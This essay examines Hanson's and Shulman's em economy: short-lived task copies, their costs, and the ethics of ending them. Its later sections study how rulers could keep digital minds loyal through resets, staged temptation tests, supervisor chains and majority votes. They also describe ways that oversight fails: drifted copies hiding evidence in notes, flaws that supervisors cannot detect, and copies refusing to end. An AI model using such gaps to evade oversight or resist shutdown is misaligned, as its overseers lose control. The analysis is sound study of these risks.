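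Shulman cites three studies, on lost sleep, short breaks from computer work and very long hospital shifts, as evidence that this gap could be large. None of them compares people's best hours with their average ones. The hospital study, *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006), used 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 American doctors in their first year of hospital training. Doctors reported a significant medical error that they blamed on tiredness in 3.8 per cent of months with no shift of 24 hours or longer, and in 16 per cent of months with five or more such shifts.

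The difference is large, but the long shifts averaged 32 hours, and the doctors themselves judged which errors were due to tiredness. Errors they attributed to other causes rose much less. The survey is good evidence that exhausted people make more mistakes. But an employer could avoid most of those mistakes by letting persisting workers sleep, so we learn little from the survey about what a fresh copy adds.

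The survey is stronger evidence against another scheme that Slate Star Codex describes, in which one em takes every day off while a thousand copies of him work for 24 hours and then end. Barger and colleagues note that being awake for 24 hours impairs people about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.10 per cent. Twenty-four copies working an hour each would do better than one working for 24 hours, though each would need its own briefing.

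Sleep research supports one part of Shulman's procedure, measuring how well a state works. People who sleep six hours or less a night can come to think as badly as if they had missed up to two whole nights, and they hardly notice. A worker's own opinion of when she is at her best may therefore be a poor guide to which state to save.

Hanson's fatigue figures suggest that tiredness explains very little of a 1.5-fold gap. A copy that starts fresh averages 3 per cent below its starting level over an hour, and so does a persisting worker who starts fresh after each break. The rest of the gap would have to come from mood, interest in the job or freedom from distraction, which may well vary a great deal. The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* suggests that employers would revert a depressed or lovesick em to a version from before the trouble began. But the factor of 1.5 remains a guess, and the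 saving from rest is much more certain.

Every task copy starts with a handover, and a fresh worker can do worse than a tired one who knows the case. *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, a commentary on the hospital survey, reports that some earlier studies of shorter hours for trainee doctors found fewer errors or complications, some found more, and some found no change. One likely reason is that shorter hours mean more handovers, and the doctor who takes over knows less about the patient.

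### What the copy would have learned

A persisting worker costs more but keeps her experience. In the example, a one-hour job costs 0.83 run-hours less if a task copy does it. At the persisting worker's price of 2.0 run-hours per hour, that difference would buy another 25 minutes of her work. The employer should therefore give her the job if the experience would save her at least 25 minutes over her next 1,000 hours of work, an improvement of 0.042 per cent.

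If task copies could also do the extra work, each extra hour would be worth only the 1.17 run-hours a task copy would need for it. The job would then have to make her about 0.07 per cent better, which is a somewhat higher threshold.

In many jobs, workers improve too slowly to reach either threshold, though both are small. A newcomer who gets 1 per cent better with each 12-hour day gains about 0.08 per cent an hour, which is enough. An experienced worker who gets 5 per cent better in a year gains about 0.001 per cent an hour, less than a thirtieth of the lower threshold. It would therefore be wasteful to end the newcomer after an hour, but the experienced worker learns too little to justify paying for sleep.

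The threshold depends heavily on how long a lesson stays useful. If it helps for only 100 hours, because it concerns the quirks of one client's accounts, the threshold rises from 0.042 to 0.42 per cent. If it helps for 10,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.0042 per cent. A skill that lasted through a subjective century of 12-hour days would be worth keeping for an improvement of one ten-thousandth of 1 per cent, so even the veteran ought to keep her memories in that case. But the employer doesn't need every copy of the veteran to keep them. The plumber carries forward the memories of only one copy in a thousand, and all of the next day's copies start with them.

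Experience also carries over between tasks. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on the economics of AI, suggests that employers bundle tasks into jobs partly because doing one task makes people better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a bundle has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Task copies might have the same problem. If reading contracts makes a lawyer better at negotiating them, an employer who gives all the reading to task copies will have a worse negotiator. The employer might do better to hand over the whole bundle or none of it.

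### Why Hanson expects so many of them

Learning matters less in Hanson's economy than in ours because of the age of the workers. Humans are most productive at about 40 to 50, and the *Introduction* to his book puts most ems near a peak between 50 and a few centuries. At the peak, another year of experience makes a worker no better on average, because the loss of flexibility cancels out what she learns. An employer who ends her copies after an hour therefore gives up very little, whereas a worker who kept running would eventually become too inflexible to compete. A saved state stays at its peak as long as the work doesn't change.

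A typical em might experience a long time before its work changed. If the economy doubles every month, an em running at a thousand times human speed lives through about 83 subjective years per doubling, and Hanson thinks that such ems would hardly need to retrain during a century-long career. Slower ems would see their jobs change during their careers, so the lessons they missed would matter more.

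Employers can also pay for learning once and use it many times. Suppose an em trains for 20,000 hours at 2.0 run-hours each, or 40,000 run-hours in total. If her copies then do a million one-hour jobs, the training adds only 0.04 run-hours to each. Employers of humans can't do this, because every new lawyer has to learn the law separately, much of it on the job. Shulman expects training to matter more than fresh copies in the long run. Starting each job from the peak state raises output once, while improvements in training can build on each other.

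Hanson adds that employers would want trainees to vary a lot but workers to vary little. If a hundred trainees turn out differently, the employer can copy the best one and forget about the others, but after that, surprises are mostly unwelcome. Ems at their peak would therefore remember a youth of hard and varied work, followed more recently by leisure and experiences meant to keep their performance steady. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, describes a society where almost everybody is at their peak age and peak time of day, and feels as if they have just had a restful holiday.

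In a competitive trade where task copies need 1.17 run-hours per hour of work and lose little by forgetting, a persisting worker who needs 2.0 can't match their price. She can still earn a living where her memory is worth the extra run time. Hanson's prediction that most ems would be task copies is therefore fairly convincing for routine work that ems already know well. It is weaker for research, or for any trade so new that nobody has reached their peak.

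### Jobs that need a memory

Task copies suit work that takes about an hour, that somebody can explain in a few minutes, and that an experienced worker has done many times before, such as repairing a pipe or checking a standard contract. Many other jobs fit badly, often because of the briefing. A one-hour copy that needs another hour for briefing and reporting uses 2.0 run-hours per hour of work, the same as the persisting worker. A ten-minute copy reaches the same ratio with only ten minutes of briefing and reporting, so very short jobs are suitable only if the copy already knows what to do when it wakes up.

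Short-lived copies also need someone to give them instructions and read their reports. If a persisting manager spends five minutes on each one-hour copy, that adds about 0.17 run-hours and cuts the saving from 1.7 times to 1.5 times, assuming a persisting worker would need no supervision. Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage. That would shorten the wait for a manager but wouldn't lower the cost, because a manager's run-hours cost the same at any speed.

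Shulman's snapshots help when many jobs need the same background. For example, a lawyer might need ten hours to read a case file before doing 40 separate one-hour jobs. If 40 copies each read the file, the work takes about 447 run-hours, far more than the 100 that a persisting lawyer would need. If the lawyer reads it once, sleeps, and goes into storage the next morning, the total is 71 run-hours: 24 for her day and 47 for the 40 copies. The night's sleep is worthwhile because a snapshot taken right after ten hours of reading would preserve her tiredness along with her knowledge. With only five jobs, the snapshot and the persisting lawyer would use about the same number of run-hours.

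That calculation assumes that no job depends on the result of another, which is rarely true of long projects. Hanson imagines a software developer who designs the main parts of a large program and then splits into copies, one for each part. Each copy divides its part and splits again. When the smallest pieces are finished and tested, one copy stays to test each larger piece and the others end. This repeats until a single developer is left with the whole program.

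The copies start with the same design in mind, so they need fewer meetings. But if one of them discovers that the design is wrong, the others don't know, and a hundred copies form 4,950 pairs who may need to talk to each other. The developer who remains at the end remembers writing only one small piece. If another piece fails a month later, he has to work out what its author was thinking from the code and notes, unless somebody saved that author before he ended.

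Relationships are even harder to divide. If two friends each become a dozen copies, it isn't clear which copies are friends with which, or whom to invite to a party. Hanson's answer is to copy whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems, who work together, find friends and lovers within the team, and end or retire together. He expects this mainly in trades that employ many ems. In small specialist trades, colleagues would coordinate less about when they start and retire.

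Copying the team together preserves friendships within it, but customers are usually outside the team. A client who told his lawyer about his divorce last week won't want to start again with a copy of her saved before they spoke. The copy could read the file notes in a few minutes, which might be enough for drawing up the papers. For advice on whether to accept his wife's offer, the firm would probably do better to pay for a lawyer who rests overnight and still remembers him the next day.

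## Ending a copy: death, forgetting and consent

In Hanson's example, a plumber splits into a thousand copies each morning, and 999 of them end two hours later. If those endings are deaths, 170 such plumbers have about as many deaths a day as the whole human race does now. Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom all describe ems who instead see such an ending as a lapse of memory. On that view, the plumber loses only 999 mornings of fixing pipes. An economy of task copies needs workers who share this view or have some other reason to accept being ended.

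### Why an ending might be only forgetting

In 1994, Hanson used a business gamble to compare death with forgetting. An em could make a copy that might earn a fortune but will more likely fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would decline because they would see the copy's end as death. Others would think it little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their memories since the last copy was made.

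The comparison to forgetting assumes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning that somebody later has your memories, intentions and character. When a task copy ends, other copies from the same template still have almost all of its psychology, so on this view the ending destroys only the memories of its last hour or so.

For the claim about survival, Shulman relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is Relation R, not personal identity. He defined Relation R as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's breakfast or carrying out last week's plan. It is strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity consists of overlapping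 chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being six, but she is continuous with that girl because each day in between is strongly connected to the next. Parfit was willing to count any cause as the right one. The claim that ems survive depends on this, because copying a computer file is not how one day of a human life normally leads to the next.

Relation R fits the ended copy less well than it first appears to. Suppose an employer saves a lawyer's state at eight o'clock, runs a copy until nine and ends it, then starts a fresh copy from the saved state. Both copies are continuous with the lawyer as she was at eight, but nobody is a continuation of the first copy as it was at nine. The two copies are connected only through the eight o'clock state, so nobody will remember what the first copy read at half past eight or do what it decided at ten to nine.

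Shulman attributes the forgetting view to people who emphasise psychological similarity, which siblings have. He does not claim that Relation R holds between siblings, so the argument depends on a more permissive view of survival than the one he quotes.

Parfit described sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but erase her memory of the second half of that hour by morning. During that half-hour she is in the same position as the task copy, because nobody tomorrow will remember it or act on what she decides in it. Yet hardly anyone would say that taking the pill kills her. If this break in psychological continuity isn't fatal for her, some further fact is needed to explain why it would be fatal for the copy. The obvious difference is that her body and brain are still there in the morning. That is a reasonable reply, but anyone who gives it no longer holds that only psychology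 matters.

The timing of the copies also affects how an ending looks. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious robot with a humanlike mind, who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Schwitzgebel points out that if someone had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, two women would have lived separate lives. He uses this to ask whether the restored Shriya is guilty of a crime the first one committed in July.

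The same comparison is awkward for the forgetting argument. If two Shriyas had been alive since March, most people would say that one of them died in August, but if one Shriya was restored afterwards, many would say that she lost five months. The parachutist's experience is the same in both cases, and it is hard to see how the date on which a technician switches on another body could decide whether she died. Task copies constantly raise this problem. The surgeon's copies work one after another, so their endings look like forgetting, while the plumber's work side by side, so their endings look like deaths, yet the same description ought to apply to both.

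### How many people accept the premise

Shulman cites a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, which asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. In the 2020 survey, about 40 per cent said the person dies and 35 per cent said the person survives. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and more than half the philosophers said the person would die, while just over a quarter said the person would survive.

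These figures mainly help predict who would agree to a scan. People who think uploading is fatal will probably refuse, so ems will come disproportionately from the quarter who think it isn't. Shulman also notes that the teletransporter question concerns only descendants. A philosopher can believe that she would survive as the person who steps out, and still think that a copy who ends while its sibling lives on has died. Support for the claim that the copy has merely forgotten is probably lower than any of these figures.

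### From an hour to thirty years

If a template is saved at the age of 50, a copy that runs for an hour and then ends loses about one part in 438,000 of the life it remembers. The loss is one part in 18,000 for a copy that runs for a day, 2 per cent for a year, and more than a third for a copy that runs for thirty years and ends at 80. The 50-year-old who replaces that last copy may share neither its opinions nor its friends.

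Schwitzgebel likewise varies the time since the last backup in Shriya's case. If she hadn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, her friends would get back a woman of 25 instead of 35. If her last backup dated from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow into somebody else entirely, which he thinks would be much more like death. He suggests that death may be a matter of degree. Promises also seem to weaken as the backup gets older. If Shriya were restored from a backup five months old, she perhaps ought to give a lecture she had agreed to give, but maybe not if the backup were five years old, and presumably not if she were restored as a child.

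This seems right, but length of time is only a rough guide. The loss depends on how much the copy has formed since the save that exists in no one else. A year of checking standard contracts may change a copy less than one afternoon in which it falls in love or loses its faith. Task copies learn little from the routine jobs that suit them, which also makes their endings easier to regard as forgetting. The age of the saved state doesn't matter, since a copy that runs for an hour from a twenty-year-old save loses only that hour.

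It is less clear whether the losses add up. The plumber's 999 copies lose a total of 1,998 hours of experience every day, or about 83 days. One man who forgot 83 days would have suffered a serious injury. But no copy loses more than two hours, and the man who splits again the next morning is missing nothing he ever had. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person will count 999 deaths, while someone who thinks they are all the plumber may count no injury. The loss only looks like 83 days to someone who treats the copies as one person when adding up the hours and as many people when deciding what was lost. Everyone should agree, however, that the plumber is dead if the last running copy ends and nobody has kept a saved state.

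### Accepting death, and not minding it

A copy can believe that its ending is a real death and still agree to it. Shulman's example is a soldier who would give her life for her country. He thinks she might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who cares only about results might also agree to make way for another emulation that would do more good.

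The soldier dies for her country, but a task copy's death saves only 0.83 run-hours on a one-hour job, worth about 4 dollars at the invented price. Few soldiers would die for that. Shulman can reply that the copy is accepting a policy, and that a clan which follows it in every job will outgrow its rivals and achieve whatever its members care about. This makes sense for someone who cares intensely about the clan or its cause. Most people's work doesn't serve anything they would die for, so this route probably suits an army or a religious order better than an ordinary business.

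Ems who accept endings may also become the majority without anyone persuading the rest. Hanson argued that evolution would favour ems who see the end of a copy as forgetting, because they take profitable gambles that others refuse. Investors would speed this up by seeking out these ems as the most likely to repay a loan. If one em in a thousand doesn't mind ending, and its copies double every month while the number of other ems stays the same, those copies make up half the population after ten months.

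Shulman adds that even an em who cares only about her own descendants has a reason to change how they feel about each other. An em who makes two copies and cares equally about both gets more of what she wants if each copy also cares equally about both. She would therefore train them to see a sibling's survival as nearly as good as their own.

Both mechanisms can explain why nearly every worker in such an economy would be calm about ending. They provide no evidence that the workers are right, because an employer or lender gains just as much from a calm worker who is mistaken. Philosophers would therefore learn little about whether ending is death by asking the ems.

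### Moral objections to casual endings

Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* under the heading of voluntary slavery and casual death. Businesses that can start a worker as easily as loading a program would stop workers just as easily when demand fell, and many workers might live for a single subjective day. He was unsure what to call this, since "kill" may sound too brutal and "end" too soft. The difficulty is partly that an em can stop running without its information being erased, while in a human death the two normally happen together. He thought a temporary stop might matter no more than sleep, while a permanent one might be like an irreversible coma. Some ems might identify with their whole clan and so not see their own end as a death. But he warned that even if all the workers were content, the arrangement could be deeply wrong on other grounds, though moral theories disagree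 about those grounds.

Bradley and Saad (2025) give one such ground in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people, then trains and tests her until she is safe to sell. The company rolls her back to fresher states instead of letting her sleep, and gives parts of problems to copies that exist just long enough to solve them. Bradley and Saad argue that, by ordinary moral standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs that person unless there is a special excuse such as self-defence. The company can't claim self-defence against most of the Emmas, because they threaten nobody, and if one is dangerous, the company created that danger by making her.

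Bradley and Saad's charge is more convincing for some copies than for others. The company keeps altering Emma during training, so a deleted version may have had beliefs and feelings that no remaining version shares. The same would be true of the rejected copies in Shulman's educational experiments. The charge is harder to sustain for a task copy that ends an hour after it was made from an unaltered template. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of copying and memory loss, and according to the forgetting argument, the task copy's case is one of them.

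Bradley and Saad reject an employer's possible defence that the copy had a pleasant hour and would otherwise have had no hour at all. They quote Schwitzgebel's remark that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. Treating someone well doesn't cancel a wrong to that person, let alone a wrong to someone else.

That last point makes it hard for employers to use several defences at once. Suppose an employer gives the plumber a luxurious afternoon off to make up for the 999 copies that ended at lunchtime. This compensates the copies only if they and he are the same person in the way that matters. But in that case he also worked all 999 of their mornings, and the employer can't dismiss any misery during that work as somebody else's.

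Misery also counts whether or not anyone remembers it, which is why a patient who will forget an operation still needs an anaesthetic. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg also considers the "partial death" of somebody with a backup less bad than an ordinary death. These views are compatible, because a surviving template makes the end of a copy less of a loss but does not reduce any pain the copy felt beforehand.

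Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, observes that systems of individual rights assume stable, countable persons, and that minds able to divide and merge at will violate this assumption. If an employer had 1,000 copies of a plumber at nine in the morning and ended 999 of them at eleven, a court that counted each copy as a person would have to recognise 999 killings. If the court instead counted all the copies as one person, it would have no victim to protect when the employer tortured a single copy and left the rest alone.

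### Whether consent given beforehand counts

Employers would point out that everybody agreed. Hanson's contract lawyer settles the terms of her copy's life before the copy exists. She is far better placed to decide for the copy than a parent is for a child, since the copy will begin with her exact tastes and memories, including the memory of having agreed.

The value of this consent depends on whom she thinks she is consenting for. If she believes she will be the copy, she is accepting a risk to herself, but if she believes the copy is someone else, she is giving up another person's life, possibly for a fee. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, predicted that employers could find people willing to be copied with minimal or no assurances for the copy. The obvious candidates were egoists who don't identify with their copies. Their consent is the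 easiest to get, but it is worth the least because they don't think the risk is theirs.

A copy may also change its mind. Suppose that the lawyer agreed at eight o'clock to an hour's work and then an ending, and that at ten to nine her copy would rather go on. The employer can argue that she received computing time on terms she understood, and that nobody would provide it if she could withdraw at the last minute. But people can usually withdraw consent to an operation until the anaesthetic takes effect, whatever they signed the week before, and most legal systems won't enforce a contract to become a slave. Under both rules, some decisions are too important for an earlier self to settle. The copy also knows how it feels to have ten minutes left, which the lawyer didn't know at eight.

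Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if a suffering copy can go to court, nobody can arrange to split in two so that one copy suffers and the other profits. That is a good reason to allow the appeal when the suffering is torture. But if a copy made to do an hour of contract law can also appeal, an employer has to plan for copies who refuse to end, and some of them may have little left to lose by causing trouble.

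Bradley and Saad imagine Emma cheerfully saying how much she enjoys filing tax returns. They reply that her maker produced this cheerfulness by deceiving her, frightening her and deleting her objections, which is a good reason to discount what she says. Hanson's ems are different, at least at first, because employers choose among people whose attitudes they didn't create. A fire brigade doesn't manipulate people by hiring those who are comfortable on ladders. But if trainers breed generation after generation of copies for their calm about ending, as Shulman's method would allow, the difference from Emma shrinks and eventually disappears.

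Poverty weakens consent even without manipulation. If wages barely cover hardware, an em who refuses to work as a task copy may be unable to pay to keep running. She then chooses between doing the job and ending in an hour, and refusing it and ending soon afterwards.

An employer would learn more about whether copies accept ending by letting them decline than by having them sign a consent form. If thousands of copies could decline without penalty and almost none did, this would be fairly good evidence that the others accepted it. Someone would have to pay for the upkeep of those who declined.

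### What retirement would cost

Hanson offers slow retirement as an alternative to ending a copy. Running a retiree slowly costs little per hour of real time, but each hour the retiree experiences costs as much as ever, so slowing the retiree down only spreads the same expense over a longer time.

Retirement costs would also build up quickly. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson estimated that the typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed. A copy that retired to a thousandth of that speed would live at ordinary human speed. At the typical em's speed, the seven weeks of work after which one post's retirees cost as much as the post itself would take only 70 minutes of clock time.

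An employer could instead put money aside for each copy. Suppose that investments grow as fast as the economy, doubling every month, and that computing prices stay the same. A fund then earns about 0.095 per cent an hour. Running a retiree at human speed uses one run-hour every hour, so paying for it indefinitely takes a fund worth about 1,050 run-hours. The job cost 1.17 run-hours, so retiring the worker would cost about 900 times as much as the job, which no employer in a competitive trade could pay.

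At a thousandth of human speed, the fund shrinks to about 1.05 run-hours. Adding the job brings the total to 2.2, more than the 2.0 a persisting worker would have used, so the employer would do better to let her sleep. At a ten-thousandth of human speed, the total is about 1.3 and most of the saving remains, but the retiree experiences less than an hour a year. Bostrom expects the period in which humanlike emulations dominate to be very brief in calendar time, and such a retiree might experience only an afternoon of it. The fund would also run short eventually, because no economy can keep doubling every month.

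Giving retirement only to copies who ask for it is more practical. The 0.83 run-hours saved per job would cover permanent retirement at human speed if fewer than about one copy in 1,270 chose it. By the rule of three, an employer could be reasonably confident of this if about 3,800 copies, in properly varied jobs, were offered retirement and none accepted. A template whose copies often accepted would be too expensive to use for task copies. The employer would therefore have a financial reason to look for people who really don't mind ending. That is better than having a reason to ignore those who do mind, but it also adds to the pressure to train people out of their reluctance.

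A still cheaper option is to stop the copy but keep its final state. Ems who can afford regular backups should be able to afford one more save at the end. In Bostrom's terms, the copy has stopped running, but nobody has erased it. He suggested something similar for digital minds that people had wronged, who could be stored until a richer and safer society ran them again in better conditions. Storage means the copy's end is no longer certain, but how much that is worth to the copy depends on whether anybody will ever have a reason to restart it. The plumber's clan would store 999 more copies a day, and there may be little reason to restart any of them, since each is almost identical to a plumber who is already working.

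## Keeping what copies learn: new snapshots, merging and supervision

An employer in a routine trade can discard what each copy learns, but a government needs to keep it in some jobs. For example, a tax inspector might spend a year investigating smugglers, learning where they hide their money but also coming to think that the tax they avoid is unjust. Resetting her to a state saved before the investigation would remove both her sympathy for the smugglers and what she learned about their methods.

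Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this problem. They think it would be trivial to reset a digital mind as often as desired, but that an institution that constantly reset all its minds could not act competently. If a mind stored its goals separately from its knowledge, operators could restore the goals without erasing what it had learned. Some future AI systems might work that way. Human values, however, seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought spread through the mind, so learning about the world can change what a person wants.

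The three researchers list four causes of change in human goals: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An em's owner can prevent hunger, and a short career leaves little time for ageing. But working ems can hardly avoid colleagues, new information and arguments.

In an invented example of the trade-off, each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dangerous value drift per month, and the job takes six months to learn. With monthly resets, at most about one worker in 1,000 has drifted at any time, but nobody ever learns the job. With no resets for ten years, nearly everyone is an expert, but about 11 per cent have drifted by the end. With yearly resets, about 1.2 per cent have drifted just before each reset, but workers spend half their time learning. Employers have several ways to improve on these results.

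### Notes for the next copy

Each copy can write down what it has learned before it ends, which takes fewer resources than the other methods. The next copy starts with the template's tested values and reads the notes. The ruler can read them too, which is an advantage over memories in a brain that nobody knows how to interpret.

Notes preserve facts better than skills. The inspector can record that a smuggler owns a warehouse by the harbour, but she may not be able to explain why a set of accounts looks wrong to her. Notes also accumulate. In the earlier example, a task copy needed 70 minutes of running time for an hour's work, and a persisting worker needed 120. If each copy adds a sentence that takes five seconds to read, after 600 jobs a new copy has to read for 50 minutes before it starts, which cancels the saving. Somebody therefore has to shorten the file, and that person decides what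 later copies learn from it.

A copy whose values have drifted can also pass the drift on. In its notes, it might leave out the evidence against a smuggler it likes, or include the argument that won it over. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends that an institution facing a high-stakes decision start many fresh copies and give each a different summary that orders the evidence and arguments differently. If they all reach the same decision, the wording probably didn't matter. But if all the summaries come from one inspector's notes, they will all lack whatever she left out.

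### Training a new template

Shulman's snapshots, which an employer takes after a copy has trained, can preserve skills that notes don't capture. But the trained copy is slightly different from the mind that testers vetted, so that mind's clean record is weaker evidence of how the copy will behave.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests finding the smallest change to a trusted system that provides each fact or skill a field requires, then testing the result thoroughly. Ems can't be edited very much, so the nearest equivalent is probably to search for the narrowest training course. Trainers could put 1,000 copies of the inspector through different courses on smugglers' accounts and, from those that passed the exam, choose the copy whose answers on all other subjects had changed least. A month studying old ledgers might teach her nearly as much as a year among smugglers and give her less reason to pity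 them.

Repeating the tests need not cost much. Earlier, 3,000 staged temptations were enough to limit the expected number of betrayals to one among a billion copies that rarely had a chance to do harm. If each staged temptation lasts an hour and needs eleven ems, all 3,000 cost about $165,000 at $5 per run-hour.

The larger problem is that the ruler has to do this repeatedly. If each new template has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous change that the tests miss, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one gets through over ten years of monthly updates. An inspector who keeps working for ten years has the same chance of drifting, but her drift affects only one worker, while a bad template affects every copy made from it.

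Testers may also miss a slow change if they compare each template only with last month's. They might overlook a 1 per cent shift in a trait, but 70 such shifts in the same direction would double it. They can avoid this by keeping the original template and comparing every later one with it. The ruler can also return to an old template if a fault comes to light.

Competition makes careful testing harder. Shulman warns that some alterations to emulations might raise productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, and that competition could force nearly everyone to adopt them. A ruler with close rivals would face the same pressure to shorten the tests.

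### Experienced workers and fresh supervisors

For work that needs long experience, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping some workers who remember everything and having less experienced minds supervise them. In research and engineering, for example, a researcher may have to think about a topic for a long time, but copies who have spent much less time on it would need to approve every new insight or design. The supervisors' task is to prevent catastrophes, so they need not know whether each decision is the best one.

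Such supervision could take little extra running time. A fresh copy that spends an hour reviewing the researcher's 12-hour day, plus ten minutes on briefing and reporting, uses 1.17 run-hours. The researcher uses 24 run-hours a day, counting sleep and leisure, so each review adds about 5 per cent.

Fresh supervisors are limited by how little they know. A fresh copy can see that an inspector has released a known smuggler, but it probably won't see that an engineer with ten years' experience of a weapon has built in a flaw that only he could find. A supervisor who studied the weapon for long enough to find the flaw would meet many of the same ideas as the engineer, and might drift in the same way. An institution could instead use a chain, in which a copy with a year's experience checks the engineer, a copy with a month's experience checks that supervisor, and so on. This narrows each gap in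 knowledge, but the copy at the end of the chain still has to trust explanations that it can't fully check.

Supervisors could check whether each worker shares the institution's goals, or only whether the worker intends to do what some central authority wants. The three researchers tentatively prefer the second standard when the institution's goals are very complex. A supervisor can ask the inspector how the authority would rule on a hundred cases and compare her answers with its actual rulings. Supervisors have no comparable set of correct answers for testing her sense of justice. If the inspector meets a case that the rules don't cover, she should also ask the authority instead of guessing.

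This arrangement might even allow her to think the tax is unjust, as long as she still intends to apply the law as the authority interprets it. A single mistaken authority would mislead everyone, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having several, who would settle their disagreements before anyone else acted on a ruling.

### Several copies on one job

Another experienced worker may catch a fault that a fresh supervisor would miss. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes to guard against random errors, and these also work against drift that happens by chance. On the figures above, one inspector has about a 1 in 84 chance of drifting within a year. Three inspectors cost the ruler three times as much, but if they drift independently, the chance that two or more have drifted, and so can outvote the third, is about 1 in 2,400.

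This protection disappears if the work itself causes the drift. If nearly anyone who studied the smugglers for a year would come to pity them, all three inspectors will vote to let them go.

Comparing copies also works better for some jobs than for others. Three inspectors should calculate the same tax bill, so a different figure from one of them suggests it may have drifted. But three architects may design different houses even if none of them has drifted. A ruler could give the copies different experiences to make them less likely to drift in the same way, but they would then disagree more often for reasons other than drift.

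### Merging minds that learned separately

None of these methods combines what two copies have learned in one mind. If merging worked, an employer could have a thousand copies each learn something different, then merge them into one worker who knew it all. Hanson's main scenario does not include merging, because nobody in it can redesign an em's brain.

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes how merging might work. In the human brain, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves, and if surgeons cut them, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola propose doing the reverse, connecting two brains until they become one mind with access to the knowledge of both. They think this would probably take at least millions of connections, while the technology of their time could make hundreds. Between two ems, however, the connections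 would be software, so linking a neuron in one em's brain to a neuron in the other's might be no different from linking two neurons in the same brain.

A direct connection of this kind would probably leave the pair with only one stream of conscious attention. If they later disconnected, each would lose access to what the other knew. The two researchers therefore prefer an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It would first learn to work with its owner's brain and could then connect to other people's exocortices. Several streams of thought could run at once on one shared set of synapses, the connections between neurons. The system would combine the changes each stream's experience made to those synapses, so what one stream learned would become available to the others.

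The proposal assumes that most of the cortex learns by variations of a single method, which an artificial extension could also use. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on young animals in which the hearing area developed visual representations after surgeons replaced the nerve fibres that carry sound to it with fibres from the eyes. Human adults can also learn to perceive images that a device presents as patterns of touch on the tongue.

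However, two brains that learn by the same method may store what they learn in different codes. Imagine that in one lawyer's brain, cell 1 fires at the thought of guilt and cell 2 at the thought of innocence, while in another's the roles are swapped. Both lawyers reason equally well, because the rest of each brain has learned what its own cells mean. But if a technician averages the two brains cell by cell, both cells respond equally to both thoughts, and the merged lawyer can't tell guilt from innocence. Real brains store ideas across many cells, which makes it even harder to match the cells that have the same role. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten roles to just ten interchangeable cells.

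Sotala and Valpola accept that brain areas have to learn what each other's signals mean. They expect a brain and its exocortex to need at least days of shared experience to grow together, and more likely months or years. Later connections could be faster if everyone's exocortex had learned a standard interface, just as two strangers who already speak French can talk immediately.

Copies of one template would be easier to merge than copies of different templates because they start with the same code, and each cell in one has a counterpart in the other. If two copies have been apart for only an hour, operators might be able to add both sets of changes to the template. But the changes can cancel out. Suppose a connection in the template has a strength of 0.5. One copy studies tax law, which raises it to 0.7, and the other studies smuggling, which lowers it to 0.3. Adding both changes to the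 template gives 0.5 again, so that connection keeps nothing from either copy. Such clashes become more common the longer the copies learn separately, so merging would be hardest for the copies that have learned the most.

A merge could also pass on values. Sotala and Valpola suggest that people might transfer memories and skills without all the accompanying desires, but they leave open how far this is possible. The changes that help the inspector recognise a smuggler's accounts may overlap with those that make her pity his family, and operators who can't tell them apart would have to accept both or neither. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange from 2016, Hanson told a critic that nobody knows whether brains are any more modular than ordinary software. If they aren't, there may be no part of the inspector's brain that holds only her skill.

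Merging many copies would dilute a drift that affected only one of them. But if all thousand copies had become slightly more sympathetic to smugglers, averaging them would preserve that sympathy, and every later copy would start with it. Sotala and Valpola also warn that an enemy might deliberately build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group.

Merging can cause trouble even when both minds are honest. Two minds that both favour communism might discover after merging that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. Even if two minds have the same core preferences, merging them might create preferences that neither had before. A ruler would therefore need to vet a merged mind at least as carefully as any other new template.

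### Specialists that nobody can recombine

Hanson bases one of his main objections to Shulman on the difficulty of merging. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he considers a single central em that allows only brief copies of itself, perhaps in vast numbers. The copies adapt differently to different tasks, and all those adaptations may not be easy to combine in one mind. The em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task. Hanson therefore expects such a group to innovate much less.

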